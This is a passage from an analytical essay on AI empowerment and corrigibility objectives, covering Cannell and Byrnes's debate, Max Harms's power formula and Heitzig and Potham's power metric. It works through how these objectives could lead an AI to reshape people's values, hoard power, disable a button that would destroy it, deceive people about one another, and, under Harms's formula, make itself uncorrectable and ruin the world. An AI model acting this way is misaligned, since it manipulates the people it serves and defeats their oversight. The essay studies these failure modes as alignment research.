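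The result also depends on how options increase with wealth. If they grow only with the square root of wealth, the reward for changing her falls by half, to 1.4 bits. If options stop growing above some level of wealth, and the AI can make her that rich even as a spender, the reward disappears. Abundance might bring that about for food and clothing, but this is harder to imagine for things that stay scarce however rich everybody gets, such as land in a particular valley or influence over other people.

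Cannell would also say that the example exaggerates how much power people lose by spending. He argued that most spending converts one kind of power into another. An evening with friends builds social ties, for instance, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. His example of a real loss was an expensive meal eaten at home alone. If he is right, the AI would have an incentive to discourage only the desire for pleasures that leave nothing useful behind, but it would still gain by getting the solitary diner to prefer dinner parties.

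In the example, the AI is rewarded when the woman saves, whatever her reasons. If she is saving for her daughter's education, the AI gets as much reward as it would if she were a miser, until the fees are due. Over a long enough period, the reward stays highest only if she never wants to spend the money, so an incentive to encourage thrift can become the incentive Steiner described.

### Discount rates, deadlines and learned values

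Cannell suggested matching the AI's discount rate to people's own, so that it would accept some spending now at the expense of later wealth. This weakens the pressure without removing it. Suppose the AI adds up the woman's capacity at the end of every year, with each year counting δ times as much as the one before. Doubling her wealth at the start adds 1 bit in every year. Making her a saver adds 0.144 bits in the first year, 0.289 in the second, and so on. Over an unlimited future, changing her habits is worth 0.144/(1 − δ) times as much as doubling her wealth, which is 2.9 times as much if δ is 0.95 and 0.29 times if δ is 0.5.

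So a very impatient AI has much less to gain from changing her, but it also has less reason to protect her long-term interests. Cannell warned that making the AI too impatient would break the link between power and long-term goals that his proposal depends on.

Cannell and Byrnes returned to the problem in November 2022. Cannell imagined success in two stages, with the AI first building up people's power and people then spending it on what they value. Byrnes thought this sounded great but doubted that the second stage would arrive. The AI would foresee the spending and could change people during the first stage so that they no longer wanted to spend their power. He argued that if the AI always aims for people to have power later, it will never aim for them to spend it.

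Cannell answered that designers could build the AI to maximize human power at a set date, such as 2048, so that it would have no stake in how people used that power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the specific problem he had raised. But until 2048 the AI would still favor people who saved power over people who spent it, and habits people had formed by then could last long afterwards. The AI would also have no reason to protect anyone's power after that date. Cannell's fuller proposal spreads the score over many dates, with a learned discount rate and learned short-term values, which restores some of the incentive that a single date removes.

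If the AI learned people's short-term values, it would get at least some credit when the woman enjoys her expensive meal. Cannell argued, plausibly, that such values are much easier to learn than what somebody will want in fifty years. But if the AI keeps updating its model as her tastes change, it again has a direct incentive to make her easier to satisfy. Byrnes suspected that a good enough account of people's other values would make the empowerment part unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power anyway, because power helps people flourish.

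### What an identity constraint would block

Cannell also expected the AI to preserve people's identities. He reasoned that the AI can't estimate someone's future power without first finding that person in its predictions of the future. A dead person has no power, so the AI would have a reason to keep people alive. He acknowledged that people naturally change over time, and said that any realistic estimate of power will need a way to track the same individual through those changes. He didn't say in the post how much a person's values can change before she stops being the same individual.

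Byrnes worried about changes that would leave everybody recognizably alive. If automated contracts helped people cooperate better than trust and friendship do, an AI could introduce the contracts and remove people's feelings of trust. People might then be more powerful, but Byrnes would still think this was terrible. Cannell replied that the AI would need a conservative model of the humanity it was empowering, to keep it from changing people too much. He thought every workable scheme would need something similar, since otherwise the AI could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs.

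A constraint like this would block that kind of absorption, and it would stop the AI from killing the spender and counting a rich replacement as her. It probably wouldn't stop the AI from turning her into a saver, because we still regard people as the same people when they become thriftier after a health scare or the birth of a child. Limiting the speed of change wouldn't help much either. If the AI had ten years to turn her from losing 5% a year to gaining 5%, it would need to shift her by only one percentage point a year.

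Designers could instead count her as the same person only if she keeps her main values. That would protect her, but the AI would need to know what those values were, which the proposal was meant to avoid. The rule might also stop her from making changes she would welcome. Another commenter suggested that the AI should never act on people without their permission. This would rule out secret rewriting, but the AI would still benefit from being very persuasive when it asked for it.

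### The wish to die and other final choices

Death ends a person's power completely, rather than gradually reducing it as spending does. The commenter JenniferRM asked how the AI would respond to someone who had spent 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decided to die. Cannell replied that an AI that maximized only this person's power would never want them to give up. But he thought the AI might by then have made them so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered, and that an AI serving humanity as a whole might accept some suicides. One reply was that the proposal has failed if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want. The same would be true if they had to do this to give up only some of their power.

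In the saver example, if the woman died, she would lose all of her bits in every later year. The AI would therefore have a much stronger incentive to change a wish to die than to change her spending habits.

Cannell thought preventing suicide counted in the proposal's favour. He argued that any fully aligned AI would do it, including one that followed what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. His example was a happy man called Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. The happy Bob would want the AI to intervene, and the suicidal Bob would probably accept a cure if he believed it would work.

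Many people would agree about Bob, but the argument depends on a clear injury and an earlier self who would object to its effects, and JenniferRM's example has neither. The formula also wouldn't lead the AI to help Bob for the right reason. If his pain didn't limit what he could do, an AI that removed his wish to die but left him in pain would score as well as one that cured him.

Less drastic commitments raise a similar problem. Another commenter compared the lunar lander that hovered instead of landing with tourists who go deep underwater in a submarine and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell replied that the game was too short. If the lander had limited fuel and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would also be the best way to preserve their options. That seems right about the lander, but looking further ahead doesn't help as much with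 the protesters. Their protest is effective partly because they can't leave, so an assistant that kept a way out for them would defeat the protest's purpose.

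## Max Harms's measure of power and its reward for making values more random

Cannell wanted an AI to give people power without having to learn what they value. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead defined power in terms of values. While working out the definition, he noticed that its most natural version would reward an AI for making people's values more random. He fixed that fault, but in 2025 he found a much worse one and abandoned the formula.

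Harms was trying to define corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help the people in charge of it correct it, change it and shut it down. A corrigible AI doesn't manipulate those people, so he needed a way to measure manipulation. He started from the idea that manipulation is roughly the opposite of empowerment, so he had to measure power first. In his account, a person has power over some part of the world if her values shape it through her actions.

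### Queen Alice and her servants

Harms drew a diagram of causes and effects for a woman, Alice. Her environment includes everything that shapes her values, from her genes to any brainwashing, along with whatever the AI does. Her values influence her actions, and her actions influence what Harms calls the domain, which is the part of the world in question, such as her diet. The environment influences her values, her actions and the domain. Her values can also influence the domain without deliberate action, because somebody might read them from her body language. Harms assumed that no environment completely rules out any set of values, so one can always ask what Alice would have done if she had wanted something else.

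Harms first thought of measuring power by how much better things go for Alice when she acts than when she does nothing. But he didn't want to call her powerful when it doesn't matter which action she chooses. For example, an AI might watch her body language and rearrange the world to suit her as soon as she does anything at all. Acting would then be far better for her than doing nothing, whichever action she chose.

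His replacement compares her action with one that comes from different values:

Local power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

E stands for an average, and v is Alice's set of values, which gives every outcome a score. A second set of values, v′, is drawn at random from a distribution called Q. The outcome is d when Alice acts on v and d′ when she acts on v′. In both cases, her body language shows v′, and v is used to score the outcome. Only her action differs, so the formula measures how much better the outcome is, by Alice's values, because she acted on them rather than on v′.

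In Harms's main example, Alice is a queen and the domain is her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and one of the other two dishes the rest of the time. Pizza therefore arrives 64.5% of the time and the others 17.75% each, so her average dinner is worth 44.5.

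Harms calculates the second half of the formula by letting Q give each dish a random whole-number rating between −100 and 100. Every dish is then equally likely to be the favourite, so each is equally likely to arrive. Alice would rate these dinners at (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3 on average. The table shows the result for three kinds of servants.

| Servants | What Alice's dinners are worth to her | Local power |
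|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite | 80 | 0 |

The servants in the last row give her the best dinners but no power. They ignore her orders, so changing an order doesn't affect what they serve, and the two halves of the formula cancel. A score based on satisfaction would rank these servants first. Harms's formula gives them the same score as servants who bring food at random. This fits the idea that someone isn't in charge if she gets what she wants only because others have guessed it.

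### Why settled values would mean no power

The formula doesn't specify where the comparison values v′ come from. An obvious choice is the values Alice might really have, weighted by how likely each set is in her environment. With this choice, if she is certain to love pizza, v′ is always the same as v, the two halves of the formula are equal, and she has no power however well her servants obey her. Harms called this view fatalistic, because it stops treating her choices as the result of her values.

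A smaller kitchen shows what an AI would gain from this. It serves only pizza and cake, and it always brings what Alice orders. She always orders her favourite, which is worth 1 to her, while the other dish is worth 0. Let p be the probability that she loves pizza. Her own order always brings her a dinner worth 1. The comparison order brings her a dinner worth 1 if v′ happens to have the same favourite as v, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)², and 0 otherwise. Averaged over her possible tastes, her power is

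1 − [p² + (1 − p)²] = 2p(1 − p)

If she is 95% likely to love pizza, her power is 0.095. If the AI makes her equally likely to love either dish, it rises to 0.5, even though she gets what she wants every evening in both cases. The formula gives the probability that two independent draws of her taste would differ, so the AI can raise her power further when the menu is longer. With a hundred dishes and an equal chance of loving each, her power would be 0.99.

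This reward can easily exceed the reward for useful work. Suppose pizza orders always succeed, but 40% of cake orders bring pizza instead. If Alice is again 95% likely to love pizza, her power is 0.057. Fixing the kitchen so that every order succeeds would add 0.038, while randomizing her taste without fixing the kitchen would add 0.243, more than six times as much.

Harms pointed out that the measure can also reward making values less random. If the kitchen always brought the wrong dish, Alice's power would be negative, at −0.095 when her taste is fairly settled and −0.5 when it is evenly divided. An AI that couldn't fix the kitchen would score higher by making her taste more settled. But AI assistants usually make it easier for people to get what they ask for, so the incentive to make values more random is more worrying.

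Effective empowerment also rewards variety, but only in what a person does, so the tea drinker could score higher by flipping a coin each morning to choose her order. Under Harms's formula, this would give her no power because her order wouldn't depend on her values. The AI could benefit from randomness only by changing what she wants, which is arguably worse.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

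Harms's fix was to make Q a distribution that designers specify beforehand and that does not depend on Alice's environment. He wanted it to cover every possible set of values and give more weight to those with simpler descriptions. A uniform distribution works for three dishes, but most situations allow infinitely many sets of values, which no uniform distribution can cover. He called simplicity a somewhat arbitrary choice, but the fix depends on the AI being unable to alter Q through anything it does to Alice.

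He also drew the scoring values v from Q instead of using Alice's own, and averaged local power over both draws. Without this second change, only v′ would come from Q, and the AI would have an incentive to make Alice harder to please. Suppose it taught her to loathe broccoli, lowering her rating from −50 to −100. With obedient servants, her dinners would be worth slightly less to her, 67.5 instead of 70, because she still orders broccoli by mistake one time in twenty. But her local power would rise from 56.7 to 70.8, because the comparison dinners, a third of which are broccoli, would be much worse. If she instead rated every dish at 80, her local power would be zero.

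When both sets of values come from Q, her real tastes no longer affect the score. Her power is about 43 with the obedient servants and about 23 with the careless ones, whether she loves pizza or broccoli. In the two-dish kitchen with equal weights, power is 0.5 for any value of p. Q is therefore a reference distribution, and the repaired formula gives no direct reward for changing what anyone wants.

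Harms warned that an AI with such a goal would have no aversion to brainwashing, and would completely reshape people's values if that increased their power. Suppose Alice keeps her careless servants because she is fond of them. The AI could offer to train them, but it may be easier to make her stop caring about them. She would then replace them with obedient ones, and her power would rise by about 19 points at every dinner from then on. The AI therefore has an indirect incentive to weaken her fondness for them. Harms regarded such reshaping as manipulation, and to discourage it he multiplied the score by a factor that penalizes changes in values, which he admitted was crude.

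### Forcing an order and changing a taste

A reader later asked Harms why, if pizza is the easiest dish to provide, the AI wouldn't take the simpler approach of leaving Alice's values alone and getting her to order pizza every time.

Harms replied that this would leave her with no power. If she orders pizza whatever she values, her order and her dinner are the same under v and v′. In his words, "Power stems from the causal relationship between values and actions." A satisfaction score would not penalize forcing the order if she happened to love pizza, and channel capacity might not reflect it, because it measures what she could order, not what she does order. Under Harms's formula, the AI would lose all 43 points.

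But if the AI persuades Alice to love pizza, her power stays at 43, as long as she would still order cake if she loved cake. She ends up asking for pizza every night in both cases. The formula penalizes the AI for weakening the link between what she wants and what she does, but not for changing what she wants.

The same link gives the AI a reason to help Alice express herself, which Harms counted as a strength. One dinner in ten goes wrong because she misspeaks. If the AI taught her to order without mistakes, her power would rise from about 43 to about 50.

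Harms used himself to illustrate why the AI should respond to actions and not directly to wants. On Monday he might wish that he would feel more like exercising on Tuesday, but not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make that happen. An AI that served his wishes might decide that his mistrust was unjustified and change him anyway. Harms thought a corrigible AI should follow his instructions instead. The repaired formula would give the AI no reward for the change in itself. But the AI would still have a reason to make him want exercise if being fitter would make him better at getting things done, so preventing the change also depends on the penalty for changing values.

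Ignoring people's real values causes another problem when the AI looks far ahead. Harms considered adding up power at many points in time. The AI would then assume that Alice might want anything next year, and no evidence about her would change that. It might refuse to spend resources, or to shut down when she told it to, in case she later needed the resources or a powerful servant. Charlie Steiner had predicted similar hoarding from Cannell's proposal. Harms suggested putting most of the weight on the present, which would also reduce the reward for making Alice dismiss her servants, since most of that reward comes later. He wasn't sure how much weight to use, and described his ideas about time as a starting point for further work.

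### How the subtracted term rewarded ruin

In 2024, Harms wrote that the formula was certainly wrong and that using it to train a powerful AI would be a grave mistake. He thought imitating well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour would be safer. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, June 2025) still included training on a formula among several proposed ways to train corrigible language models. Citing Harms's earlier work, it suggested designing a formal measure of corrigibility, rewarding AI agents for scoring well on it with simulated principals, and using the successful runs as training data for language models.

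Later that year, while working through a small problem a reader had asked about, Harms found that the formula rewards an AI for ruining the world.

Suppose an AI can bring about any outcome it likes and can see both what Alice wants and what she orders. In the first half of the formula, her order comes from v but the wants the AI sees are v′, so the two usually conflict. In the second half, both come from v′, so they agree. The AI can therefore tell which half it is in by checking whether her order fits her wants. When they conflict, it obeys the order, which raises the first half. When they agree, it makes the outcome as bad as possible for as many sets of values as it can. This lowers the second half, which the formula subtracts, so the score rises. If v and v′ are identical, the same bad outcome appears in both halves and cancels out.

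In the two-dish kitchen, suppose both tastes are equally likely and the AI can also serve a ruined dinner that is worth −1 to everybody. Simple obedience scores 0.5. The policy just described scores 1, because it earns 1 − (−1) = 2 in the half of cases where the two tastes differ. If the ruined dinner is worth −100, the policy scores 50.5, so the AI has an incentive to make the ruined dinner worse.

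Real people generally ask for what they want, so the AI would nearly always find that Alice's order fits her wants and choose ruin. Harms expected it to start by making itself impossible to correct, since most people would hate that, and then to turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

In 2024, Harms thought the AI couldn't do much damage through the subtracted term, because in that half of the formula it sees only v′ and so can't aim at outcomes that are terrible according to v. But some outcomes are terrible by almost any standard, and Q specifies which values carry the most weight. The AI recognizes its opportunity by reading what Alice wants independently of her orders, as the body-language servants did. The formula rewarded it heavily for using that knowledge against her and not at all for using it to please her.

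This disaster doesn't require the AI to change anyone's values, and fixing Q in advance doesn't prevent it. But the disaster and the reward for random values both come from subtracting a term that measures how well things go when a person acts on other values. The AI makes values more random when it lowers that term by making other values more likely, and it causes the disaster when it lowers the term by making the outcome awful.

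### What happens without the subtraction

Harms included the subtracted term only so that a score of zero would mean having no power. The obvious fix is to drop it and maximize the remaining term, the average of v(d). Ruining a dinner then always lowers the score.

The effect on a person's tastes depends on whether the values still come from Q. The table illustrates this with the kitchen where pizza orders always succeed and 40% of cake orders bring pizza instead. It gives the AI's score for three versions of Alice under each version of the formula. The fixed distribution gives the two tastes equal weight.

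| Version of the formula | 95% likely to love cake | Equally likely to love either | 95% likely to love pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's actual values, with the subtraction | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Alice's actual values, without the subtraction | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Fixed distribution, with the subtraction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fixed distribution, without the subtraction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

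With Alice's actual values and no subtraction, the formula is her expected satisfaction, at least while the kitchen responds only to her orders. It no longer rewards an evenly divided taste, but instead rewards loving whatever is easiest to supply. Turning Alice from a likely cake lover into a likely pizza lover would raise the score by 0.36, almost as much as the 0.38 the AI could gain by making cake orders succeed every time. So removing the subtraction from the first version would have brought back the problem Berlin found in his own definition of freedom.

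Harms's patch avoids this because it keeps the fixed distribution, but he worried about how it would handle ambiguous orders. Suppose Alice asks for "pie" and means fish pie, but among the values in Q that would lead someone to ask for pie, 80% of the weight belongs to people who mean apple. The AI serves apple pie, even if it has known Alice for years, because the formula never rewards it for using anything except her order. When her order doesn't distinguish her from the typical customer, she gets what typical or simple values would favour.

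Harms also gave a more serious example than the apple pie. Most possible sets of values would be easier for the AI to satisfy if it had more power. Given an ambiguous order, it might therefore accumulate power until its principal made her meaning clear, even if she would have objected. Harms found this worrying, even though the patched formula gives the AI a reason to offer her a clearer way of expressing herself.

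One reader suggested replacing Q with a prediction of people's typical, fairly short-term goals. Apple pie would then score lower than fish pie if most people who say "pie" mean fish pie. But the direct pressure to change what people want would return if the AI kept updating the prediction from their recent orders.

Harms's other patch keeps the subtraction but adds a third set of values, v*, also drawn from Q. In the subtracted half, the order now comes from v′, while the wants that the AI sees are v*. The AI can no longer tell which half it is in by checking whether the order matches the wants. In the two-dish kitchen, ruining dinner whenever they match now scores 0.25, below the 0.5 for simple obedience, no matter how bad the ruined dinner is.

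But the subtraction can still reward harmful behavior. Suppose that when Alice orders pizza, the AI brings it and burns all the cake in the palace, and when she orders cake, it brings the cake and burns all the pizza. A pizza lover doesn't care about burnt cake, so the first half of the formula is unaffected. If a cake lover rates the result at −1 instead of 0, the subtracted half falls from 0.5 to 0 and the score doubles to 1. Alice loses nothing she wants today, but she would be worse off if her tastes changed later. Harms noticed in 2024 that his formula rewarded making one person's ideal world hateful to people with other values, though he wasn't sure then how much to worry about it.

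Harms himself objected that this patch made a complicated formula more complicated, kept the minus sign, and no longer seemed to capture what people mean by power. It also relies on pretending that the AI doesn't know what Alice wants, though the real AI will often be able to tell. Leaving that knowledge out of the formula doesn't remove it from the AI, so designers would have to train the AI to ignore it. Harms decided to discard the formalism and keep it only as a cautionary tale.

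### What is worth keeping

Removing the faulty subtracted term doesn't change Queen Alice's power scores. Under the example's random ratings, the average dish is worth 0 and no dish is bad by everyone's standards, so the term averages 0 however the servants behave. Without it, Alice's power is still about 43 with obedient servants, about 23 with careless ones, and zero when the servants ignore her orders or somebody forces her to order pizza. A measure of control therefore doesn't need a subtracted term to penalize ignoring a person's orders or dictating them.

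The argument about random values also holds. It follows arithmetically from basing the comparison on a person's actual values, so it applies to any measure of control that uses a similar comparison. Harms's warning that a fixed distribution leaves an AI free to change people holds too. If anything, it matters more now, because fixing the distribution was the part of his repair that worked.

Harms's first conclusion was that nobody should trust his mathematics. Few people had checked it, he said, and as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the institute had examined it seriously. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than trying to give an AI human values, but he has become less hopeful about approaching it by trial and error. Potham and Harms had suggested that an almost corrigible AI might help its developers make it more corrigible. Harms now doubts that small changes to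 an AI would reliably make it slightly more corrigible. He also expects the visible signs of a problem to disappear during testing well before the problem does, unless developers have a good theory of what to look for.

In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Harms writes that formulas have a limited role in developing AI with current methods but are extremely valuable as a way to "pressure-test our intuitions". His own formula did this fairly well. It started from the harmless-sounding intuition that power means getting better results from one's own values than from someone else's, and writing that as a subtraction exposed a problem. Almost none of the more than 100 applicants to the research fund he runs proposed work of this kind.

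The exception among the eight grants Harms announced in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026) was $20,000 for Xuanyi Wang, a philosophy graduate, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist who specializes in decision theory. They plan to spend eight weeks on a new definition of corrigibility and to check their proofs by computer. Harms is unsure whether they will make progress. Wang and Liu want to represent what the principal wants by using things that researchers can observe, such as written instructions to an AI and transcripts of people correcting it. That would make the definition easier to test than one based on all possible values. But if the AI's score depended on transcripts of its own conversations, the AI could again gain by influencing what its principal asked for.

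## Heitzig and Potham's objective, which counts every goal a person might have

Ram Potham, who wrote with Harms about corrigibility, has also worked on a measure of power that doesn't subtract anything. He and Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, take a list of goals a person might have, estimate how likely she would be to achieve each one if she pursued it, and add up the results. Like Harms's repaired formula, theirs ignores which goal she has. Heitzig and Potham set out the first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and published a reworked one in August 2026.

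Heitzig and Potham barely changed the central formula between the two versions, but they changed their argument for it. In 2025 they chose functions that fitted a list of desirable properties, and called one of those choices "somewhat arbitrary". In 2026 they proved that seven axioms about individual power allow only one form of the formula, apart from the units and an adjustable exponent.

### Adding up goals

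A goal in this framework is a condition that the person would like the world to satisfy, such as having cake on her table. Her capability for that goal, C, is 1 once the condition holds. Until then it is

C(now) = γ × average of C(next step)

where γ is slightly below 1 and the average covers everything that might happen next if she pursued the goal. If events end without success, C is zero. Capability is therefore her probability of success, with a discount for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.97.

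Her individual power is then

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

where ζ (zeta) is the adjustable exponent. Someone who can achieve any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, whatever ζ is.

In the kitchen with three dishes, the diner's capabilities are 1.0 for soup, 0.6 for fish and 0.3 for cake, if waiting time doesn't matter. The table uses ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

| What happens | Sum of squared capabilities | Individual power |
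|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: she loves cake | 1.45 | 0.54 bits |
| She comes to love soup | 1.45 | 0.54 bits |
| Fish improves to 0.8 | 1.73 | 0.79 bits |
| The kitchen stops making cake | 1.36 | 0.44 bits |

Her change of taste has no effect on the score, so the formula puts no direct pressure on what she wants.

The exponent ζ has to be above 1 because of an axiom about reliability. Heitzig and Potham think that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose the two tosses have four different possible results in total, each with a capability of 0.5. With ζ = 1, both people would have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person would still have 1 bit, but the second would have log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

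Their main argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes, she has log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes and she can't affect which, ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ k bits.

Squaring also makes difficult goals count for very little. The diner loses 0.09 bits if she can't get cake, and the assistant could make up for that by raising fish from 0.60 to 0.67. Without squaring (ζ = 1), it would have to raise fish to 0.90. So although the assistant gains nothing by talking her out of wanting cake, it can take away the only dish she wants and lose very little.

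Heitzig and Potham also compare individual power with channel capacity. Individual power is at least as large as channel capacity when ζ is 1, the person makes no mistakes, and each outcome is a separate goal. In the kitchen, the fourth outcome is an empty tray, which the diner could get 70% of the time by ordering cake. Her individual power would then be log₂ (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 1.38 bits, compared with a capacity of 1.26 bits. For larger ζ, individual power is at least as large as a version of capacity that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable results.

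The two measures can still rank interfaces in opposite orders. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, channel capacity was higher with seven useless switches than with the useful interface. If the list contains only the person's four possible goals, individual power is 2 bits with the useful interface and minus infinity with the switches, because the switches don't let her achieve anything on the list.

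### Allowing for mistakes

Channel capacity assumes a person could make perfect use of her options. Heitzig and Potham instead give the assistant a model of how people would act if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make. The 2025 version specified much of this model. For example, it assumed that people expected the assistant to do the worst thing it hadn't ruled out, which gave the assistant a reason to make binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham said they made this assumption to create that incentive, not for realism. In 2026 they moved most of the details to an appendix and let designers supply their own model.

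Mistakes limit how many options the assistant should offer. Suppose each option on a menu achieves a different goal, and the person picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value to her), where the one she wants is worth 1 and the others 0. The best number of options is then

k = (exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1)

A channel-capacity maximizer would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's assistant stops at a finite number, which they say avoids overwhelming people.

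That description is generous when ζ is 2. If β is 3, the menu that maximizes her power has 19 options, and she gets the one she wants only 53% of the time. With five options she would get it 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. More careful people get longer menus, so their success rate stays close to a half. If ζ were 3 and β were still 3, the menu would have only nine or ten options, and she would get the one she wants about 70% of the time.

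The model of mistakes also gives the assistant a reason to check orders before carrying them out. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, asking her to confirm once raises her capability for each of two possible goals from 0.89 to 0.96. Under the 2025 version, the assistant would ask twice, because the formula didn't count the delay from the first round of questions. In both versions, the assistant can improve her chances without knowing her goal.

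### Many people, over many years

Yang and colleagues found that bystanders often lost control when an assistant's score covered only its user. Heitzig and Potham's score covers everyone the assistant might affect:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

A larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to the people with the least power. Even at ξ = 1, taking one person from 1 bit of power to zero lowers the objective by more than raising another person from 1 bit to any finite amount would increase it.

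The long-term score combines the values of P at all future times, discounting later ones. It favours steady power over fluctuating power, and predictable power over a gamble. The 2026 version adds a separate setting for how strongly the assistant should avoid gambles.

The assistant then maximizes this score only softly. If one action scores 1 bit more than another, the assistant is 2^β times as likely to choose it, where this β describes the assistant rather than the person. Heitzig and Potham used a β of 5 in an experiment, which makes the higher-scoring action 32 times as likely. They limit the maximization because the assistant's world model may be wrong, and because their measure will "almost certainly" leave out some important aspects of power. This makes the assistant less likely to act on a mistaken score, but a large enough error will still dominate its choices.

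### Whether the assistant can foresee a change of goals

Both versions allow for people's goals to change, but an assistant has an incentive to change those goals only if it can foresee the effect of doing so.

The assistant plans with a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and everybody's actions. The model treats a person's goal as a separate input, not as part of the state. To work out the diner's capability for cake, the assistant imagines her pursuing cake until she gets it, then does the same for fish and soup. It must also forecast what she will really do in the meantime. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham did this by drawing a new goal for her at random at every step, with all goals equally likely. The 2026 equations don't specify whose goals drive this forecast.

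When goals are drawn at random, the assistant cannot change the odds of the diner's next goal. This blocks the indirect pressure in the earlier example, where the diner hired a better fishmonger once the assistant had persuaded her to love fish. The better fish would be worth 0.25 bits a day under the new score, but the assistant expects her to be equally likely to hire the fishmonger whatever anyone has said to her, so it has no incentive to persuade her.

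This protection depends on the assistant forecasting her goals poorly. A devoted cake lover doesn't change her favourite dish at random every day, and designers who noticed the error would be tempted to have the assistant forecast her actual goals. If the improved forecast included the effects of persuasion, the assistant would again be rewarded for converting her. The random draws don't protect her from accidental changes either, since the assistant can't avoid causing a change of goals that it can't foresee.

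Heitzig and Potham have published one experiment, in the 2025 version. A simulated person stood behind a locked door and wanted to reach a particular square. The assistant didn't know which square, so it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that the score can produce useful help in a small world. The simulation gave the person's goal a 1% chance of changing at each step, and the assistant couldn't influence this, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an assistant would tamper with goals. Heitzig and Potham promise larger tests in a companion paper, which doesn't appear to be public yet.

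### Changing what people do, whatever they want

Although the model can't represent a change in what the diner wants, it can represent a change in how she would act on each want. In the 2026 version, people's behaviour may depend on the assistant's past actions. If the assistant disparages cake for a month, the model could therefore represent the effect as a new habit that makes her less likely to order cake even when she wants it.

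The assistant would then lose points for the campaign. If the habit halved her capability for cake, her power would fall by 0.07 bits. This penalty protects her partly by accident, because the model counts a change of taste as a loss of ability. The protection is also unreliable, because someone watching her orders often can't tell whether her goal or her habits have changed.

New habits can also raise the long-term score. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham considered an assistant that could give a woman a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it would leave her with almost none. If she could otherwise achieve the equivalent of 100 goals for certain, and the assistant discounts the future by 1% per step, it will give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below about one in a million.

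Suppose instead that she already has the pill, the assistant can't remove it, and she has a 1% chance of taking it at each step. With the other settings at 1, a conversation that reduced this chance to zero would raise her long-term score by about 5.7 bits. The assistant would lose at most 0.014 bits because she could no longer achieve the goal of being in a coma. The model would record only that she had stopped reaching for the pill, but the easiest way to achieve this might be to change what she wants. The model can represent this indirect pressure even when it draws goals at random.

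Most people would approve of that conversation. But the same incentive applies to other habits that use up options, such as spending one's savings, though the gain is usually much smaller. It also applies to people's willingness to switch off the assistant. In most of the cases that Heitzig and Potham examined, the assistant leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed that button. It leaves the destroy button working only if people are very unlikely to press it. An assistant that could make people less inclined to press the button could leave it working and score higher still.

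### Making people believe the worst of each other

Heitzig and Potham also warn that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another. The supplement to the 2025 version includes an example in which two people, each with one goal, must decide whether to cooperate or defect.

| What they do | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
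| Only the first defects | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only the second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if the other will defect, and by defecting if the other will cooperate. If their beliefs about each other are accurate, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the assistant convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this deception raises aggregate power from −3.3 bits to −1.8, so the assistant prefers to deceive them.

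The deception changes what people believe but not their goals. It helps the assistant meet its objective because the model treats beliefs as something the assistant can influence. If designers treated goals the same way, the assistant could plan to change those too.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the assistant when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions. But they aren't sure that the deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's aggregate power. This defence is weakened by their expectation that their measure will miss important aspects of power, which could plausibly include being able to rely on what one hears about other people.

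### Which goals are on the list

Even if every goal counts equally, somebody has to decide what counts as one goal. Splitting soup into tomato and pea, each with a capability of 1.0, raises the diner's power from 0.54 to 1.29 bits without any change in the kitchen. Splitting cake into ten varieties makes improving the oven ten times as important.

The score is a sum over the goals on the list, so adding easy goals raises it, but deleting hard ones never does. A satisfaction score, by contrast, improves when people give up on what they can't have.

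Heitzig and Potham hope to derive their list of goals from the knowledge of typical human goals that language models pick up in training. One person's tastes would hardly affect this list. But if millions of people used the assistant, and its developers regularly updated the list from what people had recently written, the assistant could directly raise its future scores by encouraging lots of new, easily met wants across the whole population.

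The 2026 version warns that training could produce "convenient" goal sets and so lead to "wishful thinking". The 2025 version gave the same warning about world models but didn't mention the choice of goals.

An appendix to the 2026 version makes every possible state of the world a goal, to avoid choosing a list. Where different paths can lead to the same state, every possible continuation of events is a goal instead. This leaves less room for favouritism, but it also gives credit for things that nobody wants.

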